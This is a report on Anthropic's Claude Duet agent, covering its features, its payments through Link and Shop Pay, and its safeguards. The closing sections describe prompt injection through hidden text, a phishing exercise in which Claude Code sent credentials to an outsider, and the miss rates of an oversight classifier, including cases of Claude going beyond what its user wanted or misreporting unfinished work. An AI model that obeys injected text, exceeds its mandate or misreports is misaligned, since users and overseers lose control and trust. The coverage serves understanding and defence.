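# Claude Duet and AI shopping: what Anthropic released on the day Walmart opened to AI agents, October 2026

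## What did Anthropic release on 21 October 2026, and is it a shopping agent?

On 21 October 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, opened a preview of Claude Duet, a general work agent that can also buy things online once its user approves the purchase. Duet reads a person's email, calendar and business software in the background, reports what needs attention and carries out office tasks. Buying is a small part of the work Anthropic describes, so it is inaccurate to call Duet a shopping agent.

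The confusion arose because the American retail chain Walmart announced on the same day that AI agents would be able to shop for its customers. The news agency AFP covered both launches in one story, under a headline that made them look related.

### Agents, connectors and browser use

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks for a person through tools and accounts. A chatbot only answers questions, so it can explain to a shop owner how to find out which customers have not paid. An agent can open the accounting software, pull the list of overdue invoices, draft a reminder to each customer and ask whether to send them. After each step, the model reads the result and picks the next action, until the task is complete or the agent needs a decision from a person.

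Duet is an always-on agent, although it checks a user's accounts on a schedule rather than continuously. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) uses the term for agents that run indefinitely and decide how and when to act across many sessions. Many other agents start when someone gives them a job and stop when they finish it.

An agent like Duet can reach an outside service in two ways. One is a connector, Anthropic's name for a link between Claude and another company's service, which gives the agent a set of operations it can call by name, such as searching a mailbox, reading an event or creating an invoice. The agent can perform only those operations through that connector. Most connectors rest on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created for AI applications to find and call the tools and data of outside services. Until July 2026, for example, Claude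 could only search and read through the Microsoft 365 connector. Anthropic then added tools for drafting and sending email, managing calendar events and creating files, according to its *Release notes*, while Microsoft's chat program Teams stayed read-only. An administrator has to consent to the wider permissions before staff can use them.

The other way is browser use, in which an agent reads, clicks and types on ordinary web pages as a person would. The agent can try any page that works for a human visitor, without anyone building anything for it first, but it has to work out from the page's layout what a connector would provide as data. Anthropic sold this ability before Duet through its browser extension, Claude in Chrome, which reached all paying subscribers as a beta in December 2025.

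The difference matters for shopping because a shop that offers a connector has chosen to let agents in and can set terms, while an agent with a browser can use a shop's site without the shop's agreement. Amazon sued one maker of such an agent in 2025 for roughly this reason.

### Two announcements on one day

Anthropic and Walmart both made their announcements on Wednesday 21 October. At 1:45 pm Pacific time, Schoon (2026) reported in *Claude Duet is Anthropic's proactive AI agent*, on the technology site 9to5Google, that Anthropic was revealing Duet and taking names for a waitlist. The Straits Times published AFP's story on Walmart, *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026), at 3:47 pm Pacific. AFP gives the date of each announcement but not the time, so it is unclear which company went first.

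Meta held an earnings call the same day, six weeks after releasing its personal agent, Muse. Mark Zuckerberg said on the call that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent, according to *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI's personal AI assistant race with Duet* (Shao, 2026).

In its announcement, Walmart promised to introduce "Agent Profiles", separate entries in a customer's account for each AI agent, within the next month. Customers would then choose between approving every purchase and giving the agent a spending limit. AFP focused its story on the contrast with Amazon, which bars outside agents from its site, and named Meta's Muse as an example of an agent that could shop at Walmart.

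In The Straits Times, AFP's only sentence on Duet accurately describes it as a background agent, linked to the apps its users already have, that "can make online purchases with their approval". The headline is less precise, because it mentions Walmart's tools and then adds "as Anthropic launches its own". A reader who stops there will suppose that Anthropic also launched shopping tools, or an agent made for shopping. The South African broadcaster eNCA ran a version of the same text as *Walmart welcomes AI agents as Anthropic launches its own* (2026). In that headline "its own" can only mean an AI agent, so the claim about Anthropic is correct.

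The body of the story encourages the same impression. AFP explains what an AI agent is with three shopping tasks: searching for products, comparing prices and completing a purchase. Those examples suit a story about Walmart, but a reader who gets to Duet a few lines later has only seen agents described as shoppers.

Walmart and Anthropic acted on the same day, but the coverage cited here doesn't show that they worked together. AFP reports no joint launch or partnership, and neither Shao's article in Fortune nor Dotson's (2026) *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals* mentions Walmart. There is a technical connection, since Walmart's gateway for agents uses MCP, but MCP is an open standard that companies can adopt without a deal with Anthropic.

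### What Duet does

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), the launch announcement, presents Duet as a new app in which Claude works as "a proactive agent". Claude answers users as it does in the ordinary Claude app, but also messages them without being asked. Anthropic aims Duet at professionals and small-business owners "with more on their plates than they can track". It is available as a separate app on iOS and Android and on the claude.ai website.

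People message it by text or voice, much as they would a colleague. Claude's memory of a user carries over, as do the user's connected apps and "skills", which are saved instructions for repeated work. *I can't try Claude Duet yet, so I'm building my own* (Vonk, 2026) gives the most detailed outline of the layout, though it relies on Anthropic's descriptions because the product is not available in the Netherlands, where Vonk wrote it. The user has one main conversation and can open channels beside it, which are threads for separate topics that share the same memory. One tab holds running jobs and another, called Make, holds finished work such as a research brief or a slide deck. Only the user can mark a task as done.

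Duet runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer in a data centre, so it keeps working when the user's phone and laptop are off. The virtual machine has its own web browser. Anthropic designed Duet around Claude Opus 5.5, which it had released a month earlier, and Vonk notes that users cannot switch to a different model.

Duet starts the day with a brief on the most important items across the user's connected apps. It then checks those apps at intervals and sends a message only when it judges that something needs the user. Anthropic says this judgement makes Duet useful, but it is also the hardest part of the product to assess from outside, because users can't easily notice when Duet reads a message and decides not to mention it.

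Users can also assign Duet tasks directly. Anthropic's examples include scheduling meetings, building dashboards, making financial or sales forecasts, prototyping and building web apps. Shao adds a more proactive example, in which Duet can look through an account for unpaid invoices and draft reminders before anyone asks.

According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Duet*, the agent works with more than 6,000 connectors and plugins. A plugin is an add-on package. The Salesforce plugin, for example, brings a seller's accounts into Claude along with ready-made skills. The page mostly shows services that a small office would use: Gmail, Slack, Google Calendar, QuickBooks for bookkeeping, Gusto for payroll, and Docusign for contracts. It also shows Stripe and Shopify.

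The same page carries a worked sample, and it is worth following because it contains a payment. The user in it runs a small chain of cafés. The morning brief has five items:

- a job candidate whose other offer expires at 6 pm
- a $410,000 contract renewal that the customer has marked up
- a new branch in Chicago that still lacks a health permit
- a meeting with investors
- 27 wrong delivery orders over the weekend, with refunds already in draft

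For the Chicago branch, Duet has built a 41-item checklist from the owner's last two openings. Of these items, 33 are finished or on track, Duet is watching seven, and one needs the owner's attention that day. Duet has filled in the county's permit form, which has a $640 fee. After the owner approves the payment in Link, a Stripe payment service, Duet reports that it has paid and has asked the county for an inspection on one of two dates. In the investor thread, the owner tells Duet to split a crowded slide in two and then send the deck. Duet drafts the email and asks before sending it.

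This is advertising, so it is better evidence of what Anthropic wants Duet to be than of what it reliably does. It shows that Duet is meant to read and prepare without asking, and to stop before steps that commit the user to something. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Claude Duet Requires Approval for Sensitive Actions* (2026), those steps include sending a message, making a payment, signing a document and deleting content. The article also says Anthropic rules out securities trading and transfers between accounts, even when the user would approve them.

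Most of the technology behind Duet existed before October. Anthropic released Cowork, a tool that applies Claude to office work, in January 2026, at first on the user's own computer. It added scheduled tasks in February and, in March, a lasting conversation that users could steer from a phone. In July, Cowork sessions began to move to Anthropic's computers, so that scheduled tasks could run with no device online. In September, the company started to make all of this available from any conversation with Claude. A user who set up Cowork carefully could already get a report on their inbox every morning. With Duet, they no longer have to set the schedule or write the rules for what is worth a message. Vonk, who set out to rebuild Duet from these parts, lists this as missing from the home-made version.

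### Who can use it, and what it costs

The release is a research preview, an early version for a limited group while Anthropic learns how people use it and where it fails. Subscribers in the United States on Pro and Max, two of Anthropic's paid plans for individuals, can join a waitlist. Invitations go out in waves, EconoTimes reports, and the company has given no date for a broader release. Customers on the Team and Enterprise plans, which Anthropic sells to organisations, have to wait. This is slightly at odds with the intended audience, since a small business that had bought Claude for its whole staff through a Team plan could not use Duet on it.

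Shao raises the possibility that computing capacity affects how fast Anthropic admits people from the waitlist. The company acknowledged in April that rapid growth was straining its infrastructure, but it has not linked the waitlist to a shortage. A waitlist is also an ordinary way to release an agent that handles people's email and money.

Duet has no extra fee during the preview, but it draws on the same usage allowance as the rest of Claude. Shao points out that the background checks use some of that allowance even when the user sends nothing. According to Shao, Anthropic says it checks accounts every few hours because continual checking would reach the limits much faster.

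How much this affects subscribers depends on their plan. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* listed Pro at $20 a month, or $17 with annual billing, and Max at $100 with five times Pro's usage. The same background checks therefore use five times as large a share of a Pro subscriber's allowance as of a Max subscriber's. A Pro user who also relies on Claude for long documents or programming would probably notice. Anthropic also offers an Ultra plan at $200, but its terms for Duet name only Pro and Max. As of 23 October, Shao wrote, Anthropic had not disclosed what it would charge after the preview.

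### The limits Anthropic admits

Anthropic calls Duet an early version and says it "still might misread a thread or miscalibrate what's urgent", a statement reported by The Verge and reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Takes On Muse With Claude Duet* (2026). Such errors would affect Duet's main job, which is to decide what deserves attention. Misreading a thread could lead to a reminder to a customer who has already paid. An error about urgency is harder to notice, because the user may never learn that a message was waiting.

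The timetable adds to this, because if Duet checks an inbox at noon and again at three, an email that arrives at 12:05 waits almost three hours. In the café sample, the job candidate's other offer expires at 6 pm. Duet catches this in the morning brief, but if the news had arrived mid-afternoon, the next check might have come too late. EconoTimes lists the gap between checks among the product's limits.

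"Always-on" is therefore a generous description. The Stochastic Parrot's *Every's "Always-on" Claude Duet Label Meets a Metered Every-Few-Hours Interval* (2026), a comparison of launch coverage that AI models wrote, found the label in the headline of the publication Every, while five other outlets reported checks every few hours. Both can be true in a sense, because the virtual machine is available at any hour and a task in progress continues after the user leaves, but the watching is intermittent.

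Users also cannot see or take over Duet's browser, which runs on a machine in a data centre. They learn what happened there from Duet's messages. Claude in Chrome, by contrast, works inside the user's own browser, where the user can watch and step in. Being unable to watch hardly matters for a dashboard, which the user can inspect when it is finished, but it matters more for a purchase. Someone buying a printer themselves sees the delivery date, the seller's name and the box for an optional warranty before paying, whereas someone who lets Duet buy it sees what Duet puts in the request for approval.

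Anthropic built Duet around work, and two reports differ on what the company admitted about personal errands. Dotson writes that Duet will not treat errands such as booking tickets as urgently, while The Verge, via Slashdot, says Duet is not "as strong" at them. The Verge's account is the safer one because it quotes Anthropic's own phrase. It also describes the more serious limitation, since a user can override a low priority by asking but can't fix a lack of skill that way.

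Anthropic also warns that emails and web pages can hide instructions meant to manipulate an agent, and that its safeguards against them are imperfect.

### Why "shopping agent" is the wrong name

A shopping agent is an agent whose main work is finding, comparing and buying goods. Duet can do some of this. AFP's sentence about purchases is correct, and Anthropic deliberately supports the function. Its help centre index, *Features and capabilities*, lists a guide to using Link with Duet and another for Shop Pay, Shopify's checkout service.

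Still, hardly anything else about Duet suggests that it is meant for shopping. None of the tasks Anthropic names in its announcement is a purchase of goods. The sample payment on the product page is a county permit fee, which doesn't involve choosing a product or comparing prices. Even the Shopify connector is ambiguous, because Shopify mainly sells software for running online shops, and a small-business owner is at least as likely to want the connector for selling as for buying. The closest thing to consumer shopping that Anthropic discusses is personal errands, and it says Duet is weaker at those.

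At launch, Duet is most accurately described as a work agent that can pay for things, though there is a case for calling it a shopping agent. Small businesses constantly buy things like coffee beans and printer paper, and an agent that already reads the inbox and the accounts is well placed to notice that stock is low and propose an order. CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* (2026) calls Duet a personal agent and compares it with Muse and OpenAI's Dots, which are already popular with consumers. If Duet's users turn out to use it mostly for household orders, it will be a shopping agent in practice, whatever Anthropic intended.

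### Reviews and changes since the launch

There is little first-hand evidence, and some of it comes from Anthropic's own staff. Dotson reports that Boris Cherny, who works on the company's programming agent Claude Code, talks through his to-do list with Duet on walks, and that Karan Ahuja, who leads the Duet team, uses it to schedule interviews with users and ship code. These uses are plausible, but the people describing them have an interest in the product, and none of the uses involves buying anything.

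The Stochastic Parrot counts two hands-on reviews from outside the company in the launch coverage. It reports that they considered whether an agent has to nudge its user to count as proactive. That is a fair question because Duet is supposed to stay quiet unless something needs attention, so a tester with a calm inbox may see little happen and cannot easily tell restraint from a failure to notice. The question doesn't address how well Duet shops. Vonk's article is detailed, but it is not a review because he had no access to Duet.

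Access had not visibly widened by the end of October. Bonifacic (2026) still told readers they would first need to join a waitlist in *How to use Claude Duet when it rolls out to you*, an Engadget guide published on 31 October. Anthropic's release notes, which run to 12 November, list no change to Duet after its launch, whether in features, price or the plans that include it.

They do list a related product, Personal Finance, which Anthropic began to roll out on 5 November as a beta in the United States. It lets people link bank, credit card, loan and investment accounts to Claude, see their balances and spending on one page, and ask questions about their money. Personal Finance is part of Claude itself, and its entry does not mention Duet.

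## How does Claude Duet pay for something?

Duet pays through the user's digital wallet with another company, and the user has to approve every payment. Anthropic has guides for two such wallets, Stripe's Link and Shopify's Shop Pay. Both store a customer's cards and addresses, and both can give an agent a one-time payment credential, meaning a card number or token for a single approved purchase, so that the agent never holds the customer's real card details.

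Anthropic had left payment to other companies before. The payments news site PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic Built the Shopping Brain and Skipped the Wallet* (2026) that Anthropic offered retailers a blueprint for building shopping agents on Claude in September 2026, while checkout stayed with the retailers and their partners.

Anthropic's statements and the press coverage confirm Duet's approval step and the names of the two wallets. In their documents, Stripe and Shopify explain how payments by AI agents work in general but don't mention Duet, so its arrangement with either company may differ.

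### From request to receipt

Anthropic seems to have jobs like reordering printer paper for a small office in mind for Duet. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s New AI Agent Purchases Business Supplies* (2026), the launch announcement included purchasing business supplies among Duet's uses. Buying goods is a small part of the launch material.

Duet first has to find the paper, through a connector or in its own browser. Not every shop lets an agent finish an order in a browser, but since September 2026 browser agents have been able to check out at all eligible Shopify merchants, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Opens Store Checkouts to AI Agents* (2026).

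If the shop requires an account, the user can sign in without revealing the password to Duet. *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a form inside the Claude app that encrypts the password and sends it straight to the cloud browser, which enters it on the website. Duet needs the user's approval each time it opens a new account or makes a payment. A first order from a shop that requires an account could therefore take two approvals, one to register and one to pay.

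Duet then waits for the user's approval. The request shows the proposed action, its destination and its content, Pogorelec reports. For a purchase, these should be the payment, the shop and the order. But the description covers all sensitive actions, so it's unclear from this whether a buyer also sees the delivery date or the shipping cost. The request appears on a card outside the AI model, and nothing Duet reads on a web page can answer it. Anthropic's auto mode classifier separately checks whether the user asked for the action.

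The same rules apply to Duet's background routines. If a scheduled check finds that the office is low on paper, Duet can prepare an order, but it still has to ask before paying.

After the user approves, Duet gets a means of payment from the wallet, completes the shop's checkout and reports back. In Anthropic's café sample, the owner approves the permit fee in Link. The sample doesn't make clear whether the owner also has to approve it in the Claude app, so a Link purchase may take one approval or two. The shop would normally email its own receipt, which Duet can read if the user has connected the mailbox.

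### Link: a card number for one purchase

Stripe offers a small program that lets agents use its Link wallet, and Stripe's *Link CLI* documents the steps. To connect an agent, the user opens a web address, logs in to Link and enters a short phrase. The agent can then list the wallet's payment methods and shipping addresses, and refer to each payment method by an identifier.

Link can let an agent read the user's balances and transactions as well as make payments. According to Stripe's *Link Agent Wallet*, an app can ask for either permission without the other.

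To buy something, the agent creates a "spend request". The request must include the saved payment method, the shop's name and web address, the amount, and a description of the purchase that is at least 100 characters long. It can also list each item with its price and quantity, and break the total down into tax, shipping, discounts and other charges. Stripe's example is a request for a $35 book, with a note that the user started the purchase through a shopping assistant.

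Link sends the user a notification, and the agent keeps checking for an answer. The user can approve or deny the request, the agent can withdraw it, or it can expire. If the agent stops waiting while the request is still open, the program returns an error so that the agent doesn't treat a missing answer as approval.

Once the user approves, Link issues a virtual card with a number, a security code, an expiry date and a billing address. These go into the shop's ordinary payment form. The shop doesn't need to use Stripe or Link itself, so an agent can use the wallet at almost any online shop that takes cards. Some sellers instead support the Machine Payments Protocol, a standard that lets software pay without a checkout form. They receive a Shared Payment Token, which also works only once. If the payment fails, the agent has to create a new spend request.

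Stripe offers agent payments only to customers in the United States and Canada, but sellers can be in other countries. Duet's preview is US-only, so the customer location limit doesn't prevent any of its users from using Link.

Some of this is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic has published about Duet. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic instructs Duet never to share full payment card numbers, even when the user asks, but the virtual card's number has to get into the shop's form. The rule may apply only to the user's real cards, or software outside the model may fill in the form. Stripe's program would allow software to do this, since it hides card details by default and can save the full number to a protected file, keeping it out of the agent's transcript.

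The $640 permit fee in Anthropic's café sample is also above the $500 cap that Stripe set on a spend request as of May 2026. Stripe may have raised the cap since then, Duet may have a higher one, or Anthropic may have written the sample without checking. Anyone who wants Duet to place an order over $500 through Link should check the current limit first.

### Shop Pay: a token that the shop redeems

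With Shop Pay, the shop receives a reference to the user's wallet, usually a "Shop Token", so the agent doesn't need a card number for the shop's payment form. The shop redeems the reference with Shop Pay, which takes the money from the wallet. Shopify's *Shop Pay payment handler specification* describes two ways for an app to get the reference.

An app can place Shop Pay inside its own checkout. The user confirms the purchase there, and Shop Pay returns a token that works once, for that checkout only.

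Alternatively, the user can connect their Shop account to the app once. When the app later opens a checkout at a participating shop, the shop sends back the user's saved payment options, with labels such as the card's brand and last four digits. The app picks one by its identifier. The user can approve the purchase in Shop Pay, or set a monthly budget and let the app spend up to that amount without asking.

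It is unclear which method Duet uses. Anthropic requires approval for every payment, so either form of approval for a single purchase would work, but a budget would be a poor fit.

An agent may send the same order twice, perhaps because the connection dropped. If the second request carries the same reference key, Shopify also requires the shop to return the first result and not redeem the token again. This prevents a double charge for one order, but it wouldn't help if the agent mistakenly started a second order for the same paper.

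After approving an order, the user sometimes also has to authenticate the payment, for example through 3-D Secure, the extra check that many banks use for online card payments. In that case, the shop marks the order as in progress and supplies a link where the user can respond. The order could remain unfinished if the user puts their phone away right after approving it.

Fewer shops accept Shop Pay than card numbers. Shopify turns it on automatically for its own merchants, and other shops can register for it. Even at a participating shop, it may be unavailable for some orders because of the buyer's country, the currency or the contents of the cart, so an agent has to check at each checkout and again if the order changes. If a shop doesn't accept Shop Tokens, Shop Pay can use the wallet to create another kind of payment credential, which the shop processes through its usual payment provider.

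Shopify has also added a checkout that an agent prepares and the buyer approves. Shoppers can use it without signing in, but they must sign in to use Shop Pay and their saved addresses, according to EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents* (2026).

Shopify explains in *Using Shop with personal AI agents*, a help page for people who connect their own agents, that an agent with permission to pay first charges the last-used card, then tries the other saved cards if that payment fails. If Duet works the same way, someone who keeps business and personal cards in one wallet could end up paying for office supplies with a personal card. A token for a single checkout avoids this, because Shop Pay checks that the payment method is the one the buyer confirmed.

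### When the price changes after approval

The figures in this example are invented. The owner asks Duet for two boxes of paper at $14.80 each and a pack of pens at $13.00, which comes to $42.60. Duet requests approval for that amount and the owner agrees. The shop then adds $4.50 for shipping on the last page of the checkout, so the total rises to $47.10.

The owner agreed to pay $42.60, so the approval doesn't cover the higher total. Anthropic's rule, as Pogorelec reports it, requires approval for each payment and makes no exception for small differences. Duet should stop, show the new total and ask again. It should ask the owner to approve the whole $47.10, not just the extra $4.50, because the shop takes one payment for the order.

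If Duet carried on anyway, the result would depend on the wallet. With a Shop Token for a single checkout, Shop Pay compares the order with what the buyer confirmed, including the total, the currency and the delivery destination. Shopify states that Shop Pay refuses a checkout that the confirmed purchase doesn't cover. The shop then could not charge the $47.10, and the owner would not receive the paper or be billed for it.

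Link's handling of this is less clear. Stripe explains how an agent can change a spend request before approval and cancel one afterwards, so Duet could cancel the $42.60 request and create another for $47.10. But *Link CLI* doesn't specify whether the virtual card would decline a charge above the approved amount. If the card declines the charge, the payment fails and Duet has to start again; otherwise the shop collects $47.10, which is $4.50 more than the owner approved. The unapproved amount could be much larger on an order with high freight charges.

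An agent with $100 left in a monthly Shop Pay budget could pay the $47.10 immediately, because the budget limits how much it spends but not what it buys. Under Anthropic's rule, Duet would still have to ask before paying.

Duet can avoid most of this by going to the last page of the checkout before requesting approval. A Link spend request has separate lines for the subtotal, shipping and total, so the owner could see $42.60, $4.50 and $47.10 together and approve once. The example leaves out sales tax, which should also be listed.

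### What Duet may not do with money

Duet isn't allowed to trade securities or move money between bank accounts, even with the user's approval. For example, it can buy $47.10 worth of office supplies, but it can't sell shares to pay for them or transfer money from the business's savings to its current account.

Anthropic probably considers purchases less risky than transfers or trades. A shop may accept a return, and a one-time credential limits what a thief could do with the payment details. A mistaken transfer can empty an account and may be difficult to reverse, and a bad trade can't be returned for a refund.

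The boundary may still be unclear for a small business whose supplier wants a bank transfer instead of a card payment. Duet can pay bills with approval, but it can't move money from one bank account to another, and paying this invoice would do both. Neither Pogorelec's nor EconoTimes' wording of the ban makes clear which rule applies. The option to save a bank account in Link doesn't resolve the question either, because that account only funds purchases the user has approved.

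### Does JPMorgan Chase's block affect Duet?

JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, is stopping AI agents from shopping with credit card numbers that its customers give them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), which cites a Wall Street Journal story of 13 November. Agents are already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup.

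The block doesn't appear to cover one-time credentials. A person who pays through Link doesn't give the agent a Chase card number. Link issues a different number for the purchase, and the shop charges that one. PYMNTS also reports that Stripe uses one-time virtual cards to get agents' purchases through. Shop Pay should also be outside the block because the agent gets no card details, although the report mentions only Stripe's cards.

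This is an inference from how the block works, since PYMNTS does not report an explicit exemption from JPMorgan. If the card saved in Link is a Chase card, it presumably still funds the purchase, and JPMorgan could decline the charge if it decided to extend the block to wallet purchases by agents.

Merchants complained to the Journal that the virtual cards count as commercial cards, which cost more to accept. On a household order, the shop pays a higher fee than it would if the customer used their own consumer card, though an office buying paper might have paid with a business card anyway. *Stripe’s AI Shopping Lead Puts Card Giants on Edge* (Yang) reports that card companies are also worried, because Stripe has taken a leading position in how shopping agents pay.

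The dispute makes it more important for users to know which card their agent is charging. PYMNTS found that 52% of consumers wanted to choose how they pay when an agent arranges a $300 purchase. Every spend request in Link must specify a saved payment method, so users can check it if the approval screen displays it.

JPMorgan's November block is separate from one it announced a month earlier. On 13 October its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them, according to Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*. That earlier block doesn't stop a customer from paying a shop through a wallet, but it would stop Duet from signing in to a Chase account to check whether a payment had gone through.

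### Refunds, disputes and mistaken orders

The clearest published terms on mistaken orders are Shopify's, which make users responsible for anything a personal agent buys for them through Shop. Shopify processes these orders as though the user had placed them, and warns that an attempt to dispute a purchase "might be unsuccessful". The agent also accepts the store's refund, return and cancellation policies on the user's behalf.

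These terms may not apply to Duet. Shopify wrote them for agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes, and it allows the connection only for personal, individual use. It also bars background services that access an account without the holder "actively directing the agent on their own device". Duet would have trouble meeting those conditions because it works in the background from a data centre and is meant partly for small businesses. Anthropic has a guide to using Shop Pay with Duet, so the two companies have presumably agreed on other terms. Shopify's terms for personal agents are still a reasonable indication of who it thinks should be responsible.

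The outcome probably depends on how the mistake happened. Suppose Duet orders legal-size paper for an office that uses letter size. If the request for approval listed legal size and the owner missed it, the owner agreed to the purchase and has to rely on the shop's returns policy. If the request listed letter size and Duet put the wrong box in the cart, the owner never agreed to buy what arrived. But the shop delivered what Duet ordered, so the owner's complaint is against Anthropic, and it isn't clear that Anthropic would pay for the error. If the shop sent the wrong box, the owner has an ordinary complaint against the shop, and it shouldn't matter that an agent placed the order.

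US law may offer some protection beyond the companies' own terms, because it caps what a cardholder owes for unauthorised credit card charges. However, a bank could argue that the cardholder authorised the charge by connecting the agent to a wallet and approving its request. A screenshot of the approval screen would be useful evidence in such a dispute, so it is worth taking one before approving an expensive order.

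*Link CLI* doesn't explain how a refund reaches a customer who paid through Link. Shops usually return money to the card that paid, but with Link that card works for only one purchase. Stripe says a user who spots an error before checkout can cancel the spend request, even after approval.

The simplest precaution is to set a rule about returns before Duet buys anything. Shopify suggests giving an agent a standing instruction not to buy from stores that don't accept returns. A Duet user could do the same, and could also ask Duet to include the return period in every request for approval.

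## What stops Duet from buying the wrong thing or being tricked?

Duet can make a bad purchase in two ways. It may misread its user, for example by ordering ten boxes of paper instead of ten packs. Or an outsider may steer it through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in an email, web page or other content to make an agent act against its user's wishes.

Duet can't pay until the user approves, which is the main protection against both wrong purchases and tricks. Anthropic also checks Duet's actions automatically, defends it against hidden instructions, filters its outgoing messages and keeps passwords away from the model. The company has published error rates for some of these safeguards, but the rates are for Claude Code, its programming agent, not Duet.

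### Who approves what

In the launch announcement, Anthropic states that Duet's actions "are approved by our auto mode classifier", the automatic check on whether the user asked for an action. The company also promises that users approve payments and other sensitive steps themselves. The two statements fit together if the classifier checks every action and the user decides on some of them as well, which is how Pogorelec describes the arrangement. The published descriptions suggest this division:

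| Action | Classifier | User |
|---|---|---|
| Making a payment, opening an account | Checks it | Must approve every time |
| Sending a potentially sensitive message, signing a document, deleting something | Checks it | Must approve |
| Other steps, such as searching a shop or filling a cart | Checks them | Apparently not asked |
| Trading securities, moving money between bank accounts, using someone else's account | Barred in any case | Cannot allow it |

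Duet appears to fill carts without asking, but this is an inference, because the descriptions give examples of sensitive actions rather than a complete list. Messages are the least clear case because it's uncertain which ones Anthropic considers potentially sensitive. Users approve those, and Duet may send the others on the classifier's decision alone.

Users can't switch off Duet's payment requests, because Anthropic's safety page rules out a "don't ask again" option for payments, according to a summary that a user of the Taiwanese technology site iThome posted on 26 October. That makes Duet stricter than much of Claude. The day after Duet's launch, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, the classifier lets safe actions go ahead without approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in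 Claude Code* (2026).

### What the user can catch

A careful user can catch any mistake that appears in the request for approval. In the café sample on Anthropic's product page, the request shows the amount ($640), the purpose of the payment and the wallet, and the owner has eight minutes to answer. The deadline keeps people from approving an order hours later, when the price may have changed. But Duet is meant to work while its user is doing other things, so some requests will probably expire before the user sees them.

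Approval is less likely to catch mistakes that Duet makes earlier in the job. If Duet overlooks a cheaper shop, or a product page misleads it about the quality of the paper, the order can still look reasonable to the user.

It also fails when someone tricks the user. InfoQ (2026) describes an exercise in which a phishing attack led an employee to give Claude Code a plausible-looking instruction that would send login credentials to an outsider. Claude carried it out in 24 of 25 attempts. Similarly, an owner could believe a fake invoice and ask Duet to pay it. The payment would match the request, so the classifier would probably not flag it, and the owner would approve it.

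Duet should catch some misunderstandings before it prepares an order, because Anthropic trains Claude to ask about unclear requests. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, the company puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. Claude checks in with its user about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, but that figure doesn't measure how often it goes ahead when it should have asked, which a buyer would want to know.

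After the purchase, the user depends on Duet's own report, because nobody can watch its browser. Anthropic has tested recent models for honesty in about 4,100 simulated sessions, with another AI model looking for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, such as claiming that an unfinished task was done. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, the model behind Duet, did better than Claude Sonnet 5.5 on most of these.

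### How the auto mode classifier works

Anthropic built the classifier for Claude Code and explained its design in March 2026. Before Claude acts, a quick first filter gives a yes-or-no answer on whether to block the action. Anthropic set this filter to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the classifier reasons through the case, which clears most false alarms. Claude gets the reason for a block and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and checks with the user.

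The classifier receives only the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives two reasons for leaving out everything else. Claude's own explanations could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and web pages and emails could contain instructions hidden by an attacker. If a web page tricked Duet into trying to buy gift cards when its owner had asked for printer paper, the classifier would compare the purchase with the request, and the mismatch should be obvious.

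A drawback of this design is that the classifier can't trace where a detail came from. If a programmer asks Claude to cancel a job without naming it, the classifier can't determine whether Claude looked up the job's number or made it up. The same problem could arise with product numbers in a shop. If the classifier sees only the number of the item in Duet's cart, it may miss that Duet chose legal-size paper when the user wanted letter size.

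Anthropic also made the classifier strict about consent. It treats whatever Claude chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. This rule is hard to apply literally to shopping, since a person who asks for "more paper" leaves the brand, shop and price to Duet. Anthropic must have adapted the rule if Duet is to fill a cart at all, but it's unclear how.

### How often the classifier is wrong

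In Anthropic's March 2026 results, the classifier, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the work of Anthropic's staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted.

The last figure comes closest to measuring mistaken purchases, but it is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

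In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Sometimes the user had approved something similar earlier. Repeat orders would be especially prone to this error, because the classifier could mistake last month's approval of a paper order for permission to place this month's. This is a good reason to ask the user about each payment.

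Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since then. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real programming work and sent Anthropic the ones that succeeded. Anthropic adjusted the classifier and reported in August that its miss rate had fallen from 12% to 7%. Part of the test used attacks Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement doesn't come only from memorising the examples. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in everyday use.

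Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, an independent test from before the August changes, reports a much worse result, a miss rate of 81% across 128 scenarios. The testers made the scenarios ambiguous on purpose, and many of the risky actions were file edits, which Claude Code allows without running the classifier. The file edits have little relevance to shopping, but the ambiguity is relevant because people are often vague when they ask someone to buy something.

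### Hidden instructions

Duet reads email and web pages, so anyone who can email its user or publish a product page can give it text to read. Anthropic gives the example of an email that looks like a supplier's enquiry but contains white text, which the agent reads and the user can't see. When Duet is shopping, someone might use hidden text to try to steer it towards one seller or get it to add an item to the cart.

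To protect Claude Code, Anthropic trains its models to recognise such instructions. A separate probe scans the pages and files that Claude fetches and adds a warning when something looks like an attack. If the attack still gets through, the classifier checks the action that follows. According to the announcement, Duet's defences come from Anthropic's research on browser use, but it is unclear whether Duet has the same probe.

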